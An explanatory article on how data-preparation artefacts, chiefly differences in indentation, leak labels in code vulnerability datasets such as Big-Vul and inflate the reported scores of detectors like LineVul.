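# Preprocessing artefacts in code vulnerability benchmarks and how they inflate detection scores

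## How are vulnerability detectors trained and scored?

A vulnerability detector is a model that classifies a piece of source code, usually one function, as containing a security flaw or not. It learns from thousands of functions labelled vulnerable or non-vulnerable, whereas older analysis tools match code against patterns that security experts write by hand. Its published score therefore depends on those examples as well as on the model. If data preparation leaves the two classes different in some irrelevant way, a model can score well without learning what makes code unsafe. Judging whether this has happened requires knowing where the labels come from, what text the model receives and what the scores measure.

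### What the model has to decide

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a defect that may or may not lead to trouble. A vulnerability results from one or more weaknesses, and someone could trigger it by accident or exploit it on purpose, causing a security failure. The difference matters because, as Black (2025) explains in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, a few lines of code may look like a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory reserved for some data) while a filter elsewhere in the program keeps the dangerous input from reaching them.

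Function-level classification leaves out that wider context. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) define the task formally in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*. Let z be the source text of one function. A mapping φ turns z into a vector of numbers, and a model f with learned parameters θ computes ŷ = f(φ(z); θ), where ŷ is 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "non-vulnerable". The input includes nothing about the function's callers, so for some functions it lacks the information needed to decide whether they are vulnerable. This is a reason to ask how any model could classify nearly all of them correctly.

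### Where the labels come from

Experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of functions, so most datasets take their labels from fix commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code that repair a known vulnerability. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (Le, Du and Babar, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which takes the files as they stood just before the fix and labels as vulnerable every function that contains a line the fix changed.

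Big-Vul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ functions, follows this procedure. According to *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code* (2021), Big-Vul's makers crawled databases of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws, then wrote separate crawlers for the projects' own pages to find the link to each fix commit. The dataset covers 3,754 vulnerabilities in 348 open-source projects from 2002 to 2019. Functions that a fix changed are labelled vulnerable in their pre-fix state, and the unchanged functions in the same files are labelled non-vulnerable. Other datasets choose their non-vulnerable examples differently. Devign, for instance, takes them from commits that do not fix vulnerabilities.

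Under this method, the label "non-vulnerable" means only that a particular commit did not touch the function, which may still be vulnerable. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, prefer the label "uncertain" for this reason. Le and colleagues describe a function in the video library FFmpeg that contained an uninitialised variable for 5,121 days before anyone fixed it. During that time, 258 commits modified the function but left the faulty line in place, and Devign includes one of those intermediate versions labelled "non-vulnerable". Functions can also be wrongly labelled vulnerable. Le and colleagues dropped the Chromium browser from their copy of Big-Vul because earlier work had found that project's fix commits mostly inaccurate.

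Copies of Big-Vul also differ in size. The one that matters most here has 188,636 functions, of which 10,900 are vulnerable. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counts 11,823 vulnerable and 253,096 non-vulnerable entries before preprocessing. An unofficial copy has 217,007 rows, according to *Dataset Card for "bigvul"*. Two papers that report results on Big-Vul may therefore have used rather different data.

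Synthetic collections avoid the labelling problem because their flaws are written on purpose. The largest is the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), which NIST started in 2005. It holds more than 450,000 programs in five languages, most of them a page or two of code generated by other programs. Its best-known part is the Juliet suite, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) first released in 2011 for testing static analysers, tools that search code for flaws without running it. NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012) describes how a template engine takes a source file containing a flaw and wraps it in different patterns of control flow and data flow. A typical case has one flawed function and one or more others that do a similar job safely. The 2012 version has 61,387 cases for C and C++.

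Unlike the flaws in Big-Vul, each target flaw in the collection was planted deliberately, so its location is known. But the code is much simpler than ordinary software, which NSA warns may inflate a tool's results. NSA also notes that each type of flaw appears once, regardless of how common it is in practice. Researchers still train detectors on the collection. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) used 12,303 vulnerable and 21,057 non-vulnerable functions from it.

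### LineVul

LineVul is the detector in the best-documented case of a preprocessing artefact. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) built it on CodeBERT, a language model that other researchers had already trained on a large body of code and text.

LineVul processes a function in four steps. First, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. It uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so that common words stay whole and rare ones are split. For example, the function name "unPremulSkImageToPremul" becomes "un", "Prem", "ul", "Sk", "Image", "To", "Prem", "ul". Second, the model represents each token by a vector that encodes the token and its position. Third, 12 transformer blocks update these vectors in turn. Each block uses self-attention to mix a weighted share of all the other vectors into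 each token's vector, so a variable's use can affect the representation of its declaration many lines earlier. Finally, a single linear layer turns the result into a probability, and LineVul flags the function if the probability exceeds 0.5.

CodeBERT was trained on code from the CodeSearchNet corpus. *CommitBERT* (2021) lists the corpus's languages as Python, PHP, Go, Java, JavaScript and Ruby, which leaves out C and C++. LineVul therefore learns these two languages mostly during fine-tuning, the further training on Big-Vul's labelled functions. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single function is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Any property of the text that helps to predict the label lowers this loss, even if it is unrelated to security.

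LineVul reads only the first 512 tokens of a function and discards the rest. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025), in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, found that more than two thirds of the vulnerable lines in Big-Vul lie beyond that limit. A few very long functions may account for many of those lines, so the share of vulnerable functions affected may be smaller. Still, LineVul has to classify a good number of functions without the code that the fix changed.

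Fu and Tantithamthavorn used 80% of the functions for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the model and 10% for testing. They reported an F1 of 0.91, the standard combined score explained below. The seven earlier methods in their comparison reached between 0.19 and 0.35. (The 0.35 belongs to a detector called IVDetect, and they copied it from its authors' paper after failing to rerun the code.)

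To find the source of this jump, Fu and Tantithamthavorn removed one component at a time. Without CodeBERT's prior training, F1 fell only to 0.80. With a whole-word tokeniser in place of byte-pair encoding, it fell to 0.42, close to IVDetect's level. They suspected that the finer tokens help the model handle unusual variable and function names. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because a new tokeniser changes how all of the code is split into tokens, not just the names.

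### What the scores count

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all functions that a detector classifies correctly. It is nearly useless here because the base rate, the share of samples in a dataset that are vulnerable, is low. In LineVul's copy of Big-Vul, the base rate is 10,900 / 188,636, or 5.8%. A program that always answers "not vulnerable" finds no flaws but has an accuracy of 94.2%, because it is right about the other 177,736 functions.

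Precision and recall are more specific measures, and the counts that Al Debeyan and colleagues published when they reproduced LineVul make them easy to follow. They tested on the usual tenth of the data, 18,864 functions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 937 | 118 | 1,055 |
| Non-vulnerable | 38 | 17,771 | 17,809 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 937 / (937 + 38) = 0.96. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds: 937 / (937 + 118) = 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

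F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.92 in this case, against 0.91 in the original paper (precision 0.97, recall 0.86). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot buy a good F1 with one of them alone. The program that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero and, by the usual convention, an F1 of zero. A program that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision equals the base rate, and its F1 on the full dataset is only 0.11.

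F1 still depends heavily on the base rate, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) criticises a popular dataset drawn from FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU because about 45% of its functions are vulnerable, far more than in real software. A detector that flagged every function in such a dataset would get an F1 of 0.62.

The same arithmetic lowers a detector's precision when vulnerable functions are rarer. Chakraborty and colleagues assembled a test set from entire codebases, with 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 uncertain ones. Suppose LineVul kept the error rates in the table, finding 89% of the vulnerable functions and raising a false alarm on 0.2% of the others. It would then produce roughly 990 correct alarms and 1,950 false ones, and its precision would fall from 0.96 to about 0.34 although the model had not changed.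 A lower score on a new dataset therefore does not by itself prove that the old dataset contained a giveaway.

### From the repository to the model

Preprocessing is everything done to code between its repository and the model. The order of steps varies between projects, but a typical sequence is as follows.

1. Extraction: a script retrieves the files around a fix commit, copies out the text of each function and attaches a label.
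2. Cleaning: researchers discard samples they consider unsuitable, or delete parts of the text such as comments. The effect can be large. When Al Debeyan and colleagues deleted comments and then dropped every vulnerable function that no longer differed from its repaired version, the vulnerable class shrank from 10,900 functions to 7,716.
3. Normalisation: a program rewrites the code into a standard form, for example by trimming spaces or replacing variable names with placeholders.
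4. Splitting and balancing: researchers divide the samples into training, validation and test sets. Some then thin out the non-vulnerable functions in the training set until the classes are about equal, as in *LineVD* (2022), a detector that works on single statements.
5. Tokenisation: the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary.
6. Cutting to length: the software truncates long functions and pads short ones, so that all inputs have the same size.

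Published datasets often come with several of these steps already done, and users may not know which. In the *LineVul Replication Package*, the column of code given to the model is named "processed_func" but described as containing "the original function".

Each step can leave an artefact, a property of the samples that comes from the dataset's construction rather than the code's behaviour. Many artefacts are harmless. For instance, Juliet's generated files open with a comment marking them as tool-generated, but a flawed function and its safe counterparts usually share one file, so a detector cannot use the comment to tell them apart.

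An artefact is harmful when it is also a shortcut feature, a property that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with whether the code is vulnerable. Under Juliet's naming rules, for example, the name of the main flawed function in a C test case ends in "_bad", while the names of the safe versions begin with "good". A detector that receives the raw text can classify these functions correctly from their names alone. This is called a label leak, because information about the label reaches the model through an artefact. Partly for this reason, Black advises anyone training on Juliet to take "the greatest care".

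Holding back a test set does not expose a model's reliance on function names, because the test functions were prepared the same way and have the same names. A model that has learned to look for "_bad" will do as well on them as it did in training, and will fail only on code whose names don't mark the vulnerable functions.

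## How can preparing the data give away the label?

Juliet's function names reveal the label by design. Real code has no such names, but the scripts that prepare it can accidentally format one class differently, for example by changing its indentation. A model can then predict the label from the formatting.

### How the two classes come to look different

Any cleaning step can leak the label if it treats the vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions differently. Suppose a script deletes the spaces at the start of every line. If it runs only on the vulnerable functions, missing indentation then predicts the label, even though the code behaves exactly as before. Running it on every function instead removes any earlier difference in indentation that could have revealed the label.

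Datasets built from fix commits make it easy to process the two classes differently because they hold more information about one than the other. A vulnerable function comes with a repaired version and a record of the changed lines, which an unchanged function lacks. Big-Vul keeps this extra material in separate fields. Al Debeyan and colleagues point out that the repaired versions are in a field that LineVul does not use, and Pintore and colleagues find the flawed lines in another field, "vul_func_with_fix". A researcher might build a training set by copying the vulnerable functions from one field and the non-vulnerable ones from another. If an earlier script reformatted only one of those fields, the classes will also differ in format.

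A single rule can also affect the classes unequally. When Al Debeyan and colleagues dropped functions that no longer differed from their repaired versions, they could only remove vulnerable functions, because the others have no repaired version. A rule applied to both classes may also have an unequal effect. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that the preprocessing built into the detectors VulBERTa and Devign (which shares its name with the dataset) discards part of Big-Vul before training. The paper focuses on the loss of data, but such a filter could also remove more of one class than the other if, for example, it rejects long functions and one class has more of them.

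Even the labelling can link a function's formatting to its label. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports a manual check of 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, including Big-Vul. Some had that label only because the commit that fixed the vulnerability also made unrelated changes to them, such as removing whitespace. Such a commit puts functions with superfluous whitespace into the vulnerable class before any cleaning begins.

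### How spaces reach the model

The following C function copies a name into a buffer, first with its indentation and then without.

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int len)
{
    if (len > 64)
        return -1;
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    return 0;
}
```

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int len)
{
if (len > 64)
return -1;
memcpy(dst, src, len);
return 0;
}
```

Both versions have the same flaw. A negative length passes the check, and memcpy then treats it as a very large positive number. The indentation does not affect this. According to *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025), indentation, line breaks and extra spaces do not change the meaning of C++ code, except in preprocessor directives such as "#define" lines. The same is true of C.

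A detector can see formatting differences between two versions of a function only if preprocessing preserves them. In *Line-level Semantic Structure Learning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) note that several published pipelines strip line breaks and indentation before tokenisation. A detector using one of these pipelines would receive much the same text for versions that differ only in formatting. When they kept the whitespace, CodeBERT's accuracy on the Devign dataset rose from 63% to 65%, and that of a similar model, UniXcoder, rose from 64.8% to 68.8%. They attribute the gains to the layout itself, since a line break can show that a statement has ended and a blank line may separate two parts of a function. If so, whitespace can help a model for legitimate reasons, but an accidental formatting difference between Devign's classes would produce the same kind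 of gain, and their comparison does not rule that out.

LineVul's tokeniser works on bytes and does not discard spaces. Eight leading spaces become one token or several, depending on the merges that byte-pair encoding has learned. The last space before a word usually joins that word, so "return" with a space in front and "return" without one are different tokens. The indented function therefore contains tokens made only of spaces, which the trimmed one lacks, and many of its lines begin with different word tokens. Each token has its own vector, so a model can detect either difference without understanding C.

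These tokens also take up room in LineVul's input, which is limited to 512 tokens. Two of those mark the start and end, leaving 510 for the function. The short example has 20 leading spaces on four lines, which take about four tokens if each run of spaces becomes one token, and up to 20 if each space stays separate. Wang and colleagues count an average of 62 lines per function in Devign's training set. With six leading spaces per line, a function of that length would have 372 spaces, which would fill between an eighth and nearly three quarters of the 510 tokens, depending on how they are tokenized.

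Pintore and colleagues found that the model's length limit cuts off the ends of 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions (40%) in Big-Vul's test set. Trimming the indentation fits more of their code within the limit, so truncation cannot explain a drop in a detector's score after trimming.

### What a formatting mark is worth

A simple calculation gives the score of a classifier that ignores the code and flags every function with a certain formatting mark, such as missing indentation. Let p be the base rate, a the share of vulnerable functions with the mark, and b the share of non-vulnerable functions with it. The classifier finds exactly the vulnerable functions that have the mark, so its recall is a. Its correct alarms make up a share pa of all functions and its false alarms a share (1 − p)b, so

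precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Putting precision and recall into the formula for F1 and simplifying gives

F1 = 2pa / (pa + (1 − p)b + p).

In a sample of 10,000 functions with Big-Vul's base rate of 0.058, 580 are vulnerable and 9,420 are not. If 90% of the vulnerable functions have the mark, a classifier that flags every marked function correctly flags 522 of them. Its F1 is 0.93 if 0.2% of the other functions also have the mark, which adds about 19 false alarms, but 0.66 if 5% do, which adds 471.

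| Share of non-vulnerable functions with the mark (b) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

For a high score, the mark has to be very rare among non-vulnerable functions, because they outnumber the vulnerable ones by 16 to one. But even if one non-vulnerable function in five has it, the classifier matches the 0.35 of IVDetect, the best of the earlier detectors in LineVul's comparison. In the last row, the mark is equally common in both classes and the score is no better than flagging every function, so being able to read whitespace helps only if the whitespace differs between the classes.

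The first row is also very close to what Al Debeyan and colleagues measured when they reproduced LineVul, which was a recall of 0.89 and false alarms on 0.2% of non-vulnerable functions. This does not prove that LineVul relies on such a mark, since a detector that understood the code could have the same error rates and therefore the same F1.

Balancing the classes makes an imperfect mark look more reliable. In *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, Yin, Ni and Wang (2024) removed non-vulnerable functions from their training data until half of the samples were vulnerable, but left the test data at the original ratio. In a training set like that, a mark that appears in 90% of vulnerable functions and 5% of non-vulnerable ones has a precision of 0.95. In the test set its precision is 0.53, so nearly half of the alarms it triggers are false.

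### Why a random split hides the leak

Researchers normally prepare the whole dataset before splitting it at random, so a formatting mark carries over into the test set, as Juliet's function names do. Apart from chance variation, a and b are the same in both parts. With about 1,090 vulnerable functions in the test set, chance typically moves a = 0.9 by less than one percentage point. Repeating the experiment with other random splits therefore gives nearly the same inflated score, and a larger test set would only make the estimate of that score more precise.

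The validation set, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn used to choose the best version of LineVul, has the same weakness. If its functions contain the mark, the choice favours whichever version uses the mark best.

Stricter splits, such as putting whole projects or later years into the test set, make the task harder in other ways, but if the same scripts prepared all the data, the artefact that gives away the label remains.

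A pattern introduced by data preparation may not hold in data that someone else prepared. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained LineVul on Big-Vul, the model reached an F1 of 0.90 on a random test portion but only 0.02 on their own test set of entire codebases. The rarity of vulnerable functions in the new data explains only part of this drop, because the false positive rate also rose to roughly 11%. The two datasets differ in much more than formatting, so the result does not show which feature stopped predicting the label.

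### Why training favours the easy feature

A model could score highly by using a mark left by preprocessing, but it could in principle learn from the real evidence of flaws in the code instead. Research on shortcut learning, most of it on images, gives several reasons to expect that the model will use the mark.

Models tend to learn easy features first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe shortcuts as features that are easy to learn but misleading. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits whose colour also predicted the class. The networks learned the colour almost at once and relied mainly on the digit's shape only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches weakened it, so this reliance depends partly on how researchers train the model.

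*Position* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, summarises findings that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Missing indentation changes the average number of space tokens in a class, which is about the simplest kind of difference, whereas the flaw in the example above involves a variable's type, a check that misses negative values and a later call. The paper also suggests that networks may more readily learn patterns that are very common in their training data, which would again favour indentation because it appears on most lines of ordinary code.

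A network can learn the easy feature and ignore the hard one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined pairs of images, a handwritten 0 with a car for one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. None of the networks they trained used the vehicles, and replacing the vehicle half did not change the predictions. The same paper describes a way to find networks that do use the vehicles, so this outcome is not inevitable. But *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites evidence that the bias toward simple features can be extreme in transformers, the family that includes LineVul.

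Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which feature wins. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model and the corrections needed where the model predicts badly. For N training examples its length is, up to a constant,

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D the average number of extra bits per label due to its imperfect predictions. A model that reads a formatting mark has a small L. One that analyses code has a large L, so it wins only if

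L(code) − L(mark) < N × (D(mark) − D(code)).

More training data can push a model from the shortcut to the real feature, provided the real feature predicts the labels better. In Marty and colleagues' tests on coloured digits, networks switched features much as the theory predicts.

Applied to the mark in the table's first row, the theory suggests that real evidence has little left to contribute. At Big-Vul's base rate, recording one label takes 0.32 bits on average if nothing is known about the function, and 0.063 bits if the mark is known. Over the roughly 151,000 functions in the training set, the mark saves about 38,700 bits. All other features together can save at most another 9,500, and a model that analyses code would have to earn back its complexity from that. (This treats a real network as an ideal compressor, so it is only a rough guide.)

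Wrong labels give the mark a further advantage over the real feature. According to *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, only 39 of 100 functions sampled from Big-Vul's vulnerable class contained a vulnerability. A detector that flagged all the truly vulnerable functions and no others would therefore have a recall of about 0.39 against Big-Vul's labels. Even with no false alarms, its F1 would be about 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the mark. Because the sample is small, the true share could be about ten percentage points higher or lower, but that is far too little to close the gap. In Marty and colleagues' terms, D is then smaller for the mark than for the real feature, and no amount of additional data would favour the real feature. A detector that scores 0.9 on such labels must be using something other than the presence of a vulnerability, though not necessarily a preprocessing artefact, since functions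 changed by security fixes may have other things in common.

A model that learns a shortcut may also fail to retain other features it could have learned. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended small handwritten digits into the corner of photographs so that the digit nearly always matched the photograph's class, much as a formatting mark matches a label. They then trained some layers of a network on the marked images and others on clean ones, to see which layers caused the errors on clean test images. The early layers contributed to the errors mainly by encoding the digit, and the later layers mainly by losing features of the photograph. If code models behave similarly, removing the mark only from the test functions would leave a detector with few other features to use, and its score would understate what the same model could learn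 from code without the mark.

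## What happened when indentation was removed from LineVul's data?

Yin and colleagues found out how much LineVul depends on spaces while comparing large language models with eleven earlier models, including LineVul, on Big-Vul. LineVul's developers had reported an F1 of 0.91, but the model reached only 0.272 in this comparison.

### The cleaning experiment

A gap that large could have meant a mistake in running the model, so Yin and colleagues ran LineVul on the files its developers had released and got an F1 of 0.90. Since the model worked as described, they turned to their own data preparation, which removed blank lines, removed comments, and trimmed spaces from the start and end of every line. They applied these three steps to LineVul's files, retrained the model with unchanged settings, and tested it on the cleaned data. They then did the same with UniXcoder to see whether another transformer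 would be affected the same way.

| Data | LineVul precision | LineVul recall | LineVul F1 | UniXcoder precision | UniXcoder recall | UniXcoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Blank lines removed | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Comments removed | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Spaces trimmed | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

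Removing blank lines and comments made little difference to the scores, but trimming the spaces more than halved LineVul's F1 and cut UniXcoder's by more than two thirds, even though none of the three steps changes what the code does.

LineVul's released test set contains 1,055 vulnerable functions and 17,809 others, so the rates in the table can be converted into rough counts. With the original data, LineVul found about 907 of the vulnerable functions and raised about 48 false alarms. With the trimmed data, it found about 390 and raised about 477 false alarms. The spaces had helped it both detect vulnerable functions and avoid flagging harmless ones.

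After trimming, UniXcoder flagged only about 250 functions, while LineVul flagged about 870. UniXcoder missed far more of the vulnerable functions, but the functions it flagged were more often vulnerable. Part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.26 may therefore come from how readily each model flags functions, so the gap is only weak evidence that LineVul had learned more about code.

### Checking the figures

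Yin and colleagues do not say whether each row of the table includes the steps above it. They call trimming the third step and compare the two models' scores before it, which suggests that the steps were cumulative. If so, trimming lowered LineVul's F1 by 0.46, from 0.86 to 0.40. If each step was instead applied to the original data, the drop was 0.50. UniXcoder's F1 fell by 0.59 if the steps were cumulative and by 0.60 if they were not, so the main result is nearly the same either way.

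Blank lines and comments may also have contained clues to the label, even though removing them had little effect. When two features both predict the label, a model can lose one and rely on the other, so LineVul could have used indentation to score well without blank lines. Removing blank lines did lower LineVul's score by 0.05, which is more than the spread between published runs on the unmodified data (0.90 to 0.92). But UniXcoder's score fell by only 0.01, and Yin and colleagues report a single run for each condition.

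The experiment removed whitespace from both ends of each line at once, so it does not separate the effect of indentation from that of trailing spaces. Indentation is the more likely source of the effect, because most lines of ordinary code begin with spaces and few end with them, but some of the lost information may have been in trailing spaces.

Yin and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.95 for LineVul on the original data, which is almost certainly wrong. With a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86, the model would have missed 148 vulnerable functions and raised 48 false alarms. Those 196 errors among 18,864 functions give an accuracy of 0.99, whereas an accuracy of 0.95 would require more than 900 errors. Someone may have copied the precision, also 0.95, into the accuracy column. The F1 of 0.90 is consistent with the precision and recall, and the other seven accuracy figures are consistent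 with theirs.

After trimming, LineVul's accuracy was 0.94, lower than that of a program that never flags anything. LineVul made about 1,140 errors, while such a program would have made 1,055.

Trimming doesn't explain why LineVul scored 0.272 in the main comparison but 0.40 in the experiment, because both used trimmed code. For the main comparison, Yin and colleagues used their balanced training set of at most 17,440 functions, while the experiment used LineVul's own files, which had about 151,000. A model trained on balanced data flags functions as vulnerable more readily, and LineVul's recall was higher in the main comparison than in the experiment (0.62 against 0.37), while its precision was much lower (0.17 against 0.45).

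The main comparison also used fewer functions, because Joern, the tool that builds the code graphs some of the eleven models need, failed on many functions. Yin and colleagues dropped these, which left 101,568 functions, 5,260 of them vulnerable. LineVul's reported accuracy of 0.828 confirms that its score came from this smaller set. Its precision and recall give that accuracy if 5.2% of functions are vulnerable, as in the smaller set, but about 0.81 if 5.8% are, as in the full dataset.

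The fall from 0.91 to 0.272 reflects balancing and filtering as well as cleaning, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 better measures how much the spaces raised the score.

### Label leak or useful structure?

Yin and colleagues retrained the models on code without indentation, so unfamiliar input cannot explain LineVul's lower score. The indentation must have given the model information about the labels that it could not extract from the rest of the text.

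The spaces could have helped both models by leaking the label. If whoever prepared the Big-Vul data left the vulnerable functions with different spacing from the others, the models could have learned to recognise the difference. Alternatively, the spaces may have helped by showing which statements belong to which loop or condition. A transformer that reads code as a sequence of tokens may understand it less well without indentation.

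Yin and colleagues argue that trimming affects transformers because these models attend to every token, including tokens that have no meaning in the code. They regard the lower score as the correct one and do not raise the possibility of a leak. Their argument attributes the effect to transformers rather than to Big-Vul, which brings it closer to the structure explanation, but it does not explain the high score on the original data. If the space tokens were merely a distraction, removing them should have raised F1 or left it unchanged.

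The structure explanation does not easily account for the size of the effect. C and C++ mark blocks with braces, and trimming leaves every brace, semicolon and remaining line break in place. Where a condition has no braces, the grammar still determines which statement belongs to it. Indentation repeats this information in a form that may be easier to read, so it could plausibly help somewhat, but redundant information seems unlikely to account for half of the F1 score.

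Detectors that receive the code's structure directly also do badly on Big-Vul. Devign combines a function's syntax tree with graphs of its control flow and data flow, and IVDetect uses a graph of the dependencies between statements. In Yin and colleagues' main comparison, these two and a third graph-based detector, Reveal, scored between 0.20 and 0.23. If knowing the structure were enough to reach 0.9, they should have come much closer, although they are older designs with smaller networks, which makes the comparison imperfect. All eleven earlier models scored between 0.20 and 0.34 on the cleaned data, and six fine-tuned large language models scored between 0.21 and 0.27. LineVul scored 0.272, almost the same as the 0.270 of plain CodeBERT, the model it is built on.

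Big-Vul's wrong labels are a further difficulty. According to *DiverseVul* (2023), a paper on another dataset built from fix commits, only 25% of the vulnerable labels examined in Big-Vul were correct. This is lower than the 39% in the manual check described earlier, because the rule was stricter. A label counted as correct only if the flaw lay within that one function. Against Big-Vul's labels, a detector that flagged exactly the functions with such flaws would have an F1 of only 0.40, lower still than the 0.56 that follows from the 39% figure. So even if indentation had helped LineVul to understand flaws perfectly, that understanding could not have produced an F1 of 0.90. (That 0.40 is also LineVul's score on trimmed code is a coincidence. More than half of its alarms there were false.)

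LineVul raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of the 17,809 non-vulnerable functions, although many of them must be long and deeply nested. This counts against one possible defence of the structure explanation, which is that indentation helps a model to recognise the kind of function that security fixes tend to change, whether or not it contains a flaw. That would be a real pattern in the code and not an artefact. But long functions with deeply nested conditions might be an example of that kind, and if so, LineVul would probably have flagged more of the non-vulnerable ones.

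The leak may also explain why LineVul's score fell earlier to 0.42 with a whole-word tokeniser, which is almost the same as its score after trimming. Whole-word tokenisers commonly split text at spaces and then discard the spaces. If this one did, it also removed the indentation, and the two falls may have the same cause, though this is conjecture.

An experiment by Al Debeyan and colleagues gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Besides the cleaning described earlier, they added repaired versions of vulnerable functions to the non-vulnerable class, and they left the indentation unchanged. The flawed lines make up a median of 7% of a vulnerable function, so a repaired version is mostly the same as the original. Adding such near-copies should make the task harder, yet LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96. LineVul could have distinguished the two versions easily if their formatting differed.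 But the repaired versions enlarged the non-vulnerable class by only 5%, and the test set may not have included any, since Al Debeyan and colleagues write that they used the same test set for all models.

### Formatting changes on other datasets

If transformers needed indentation to understand C code, they would need it on every dataset. Wang and colleagues trained CodeBERT and UniXcoder with and without whitespace on Devign and ReVeal, but not on Big-Vul. ReVeal contains functions from Chromium and the Linux Debian kernel, and has one vulnerable function for every ten others, a base rate close to Big-Vul's. The next table compares their results with those of Yin and colleagues, using LineVul to represent CodeBERT on Big-Vul.

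| Dataset | Model | F1 with whitespace | F1 without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | LineVul (CodeBERT) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Big-Vul | UniXcoder | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Devign | UniXcoder | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| ReVeal | CodeBERT | 0.36 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| ReVeal | UniXcoder | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The differences on Devign and ReVeal are at most a tenth of those on Big-Vul, even though Wang and colleagues compared against code stripped of line breaks as well as indentation. On Devign, all five models they tested gained between 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy from whitespace. On part of PrimeVul, a newer dataset with more careful labels, two versions of UniXcoder gained less than one point each.

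These results are the best support for the claim that layout helps transformers, and they suggest that it helps by a few points of F1. A difference of that size on Big-Vul would be unremarkable. Layout could explain a difference of 0.50 only if it were far more useful on Big-Vul than on two other collections of C and C++ functions from open-source projects.

Wang and colleagues attribute CodeBERT's slight loss on ReVeal to the model's 400-token input limit in their tests, because the added whitespace pushed some of the code past that limit. They also found that whitespace accounts for only 6% of the tokens in ReVeal, against 23% in Devign, which may be why it made less difference in ReVeal. However, the amount of whitespace can't fully explain the results, because it makes up 20% of the tokens in their PrimeVul sample, where the gains were small.

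Wang and colleagues also trained UniXcoder on Devign and plotted its internal representations of the functions in two dimensions. The vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions formed more distinct clusters when the data kept its whitespace. The researchers take this as evidence that the model understood the code better, but a formatting difference between the classes would also separate the clusters.

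A different kind of test changes the formatting after training. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, trained LineVul and four other detectors on functions from SARD, the collection made up largely of synthetic programs. They then edited test samples to see which changes affected the predictions. To change the formatting, they applied the automatic indentation of CLion, a C and C++ code editor. LineVul lost 0.41 percentage points of precision and 0.03 of recall. SySeVR, another detector that reads code as tokens, lost 0.01 points of precision and no recall.

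Das and colleagues contradict themselves about this test. They first write that they excluded formatting and identifier names from the study to focus on features that require only a minimal change to the code. Later they explain how they changed both, and they report and discuss the results. The statement about the exclusion is probably the mistake, since the results are so specific.

Taken at face value, the test fits the leak explanation. LineVul did not rely on formatting when trained on SARD, and there is no sign that formatting in SARD depends on the label. In the Juliet cases, for example, the flawed function and its safe counterparts usually come from the same template and share a file. But the test is weaker evidence against the structure explanation than it may seem, because an editor's automatic indentation adds or tidies leading spaces rather than deleting them, so the code's layout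 remained visible. If the samples were already neatly indented, the editor may have changed very little.

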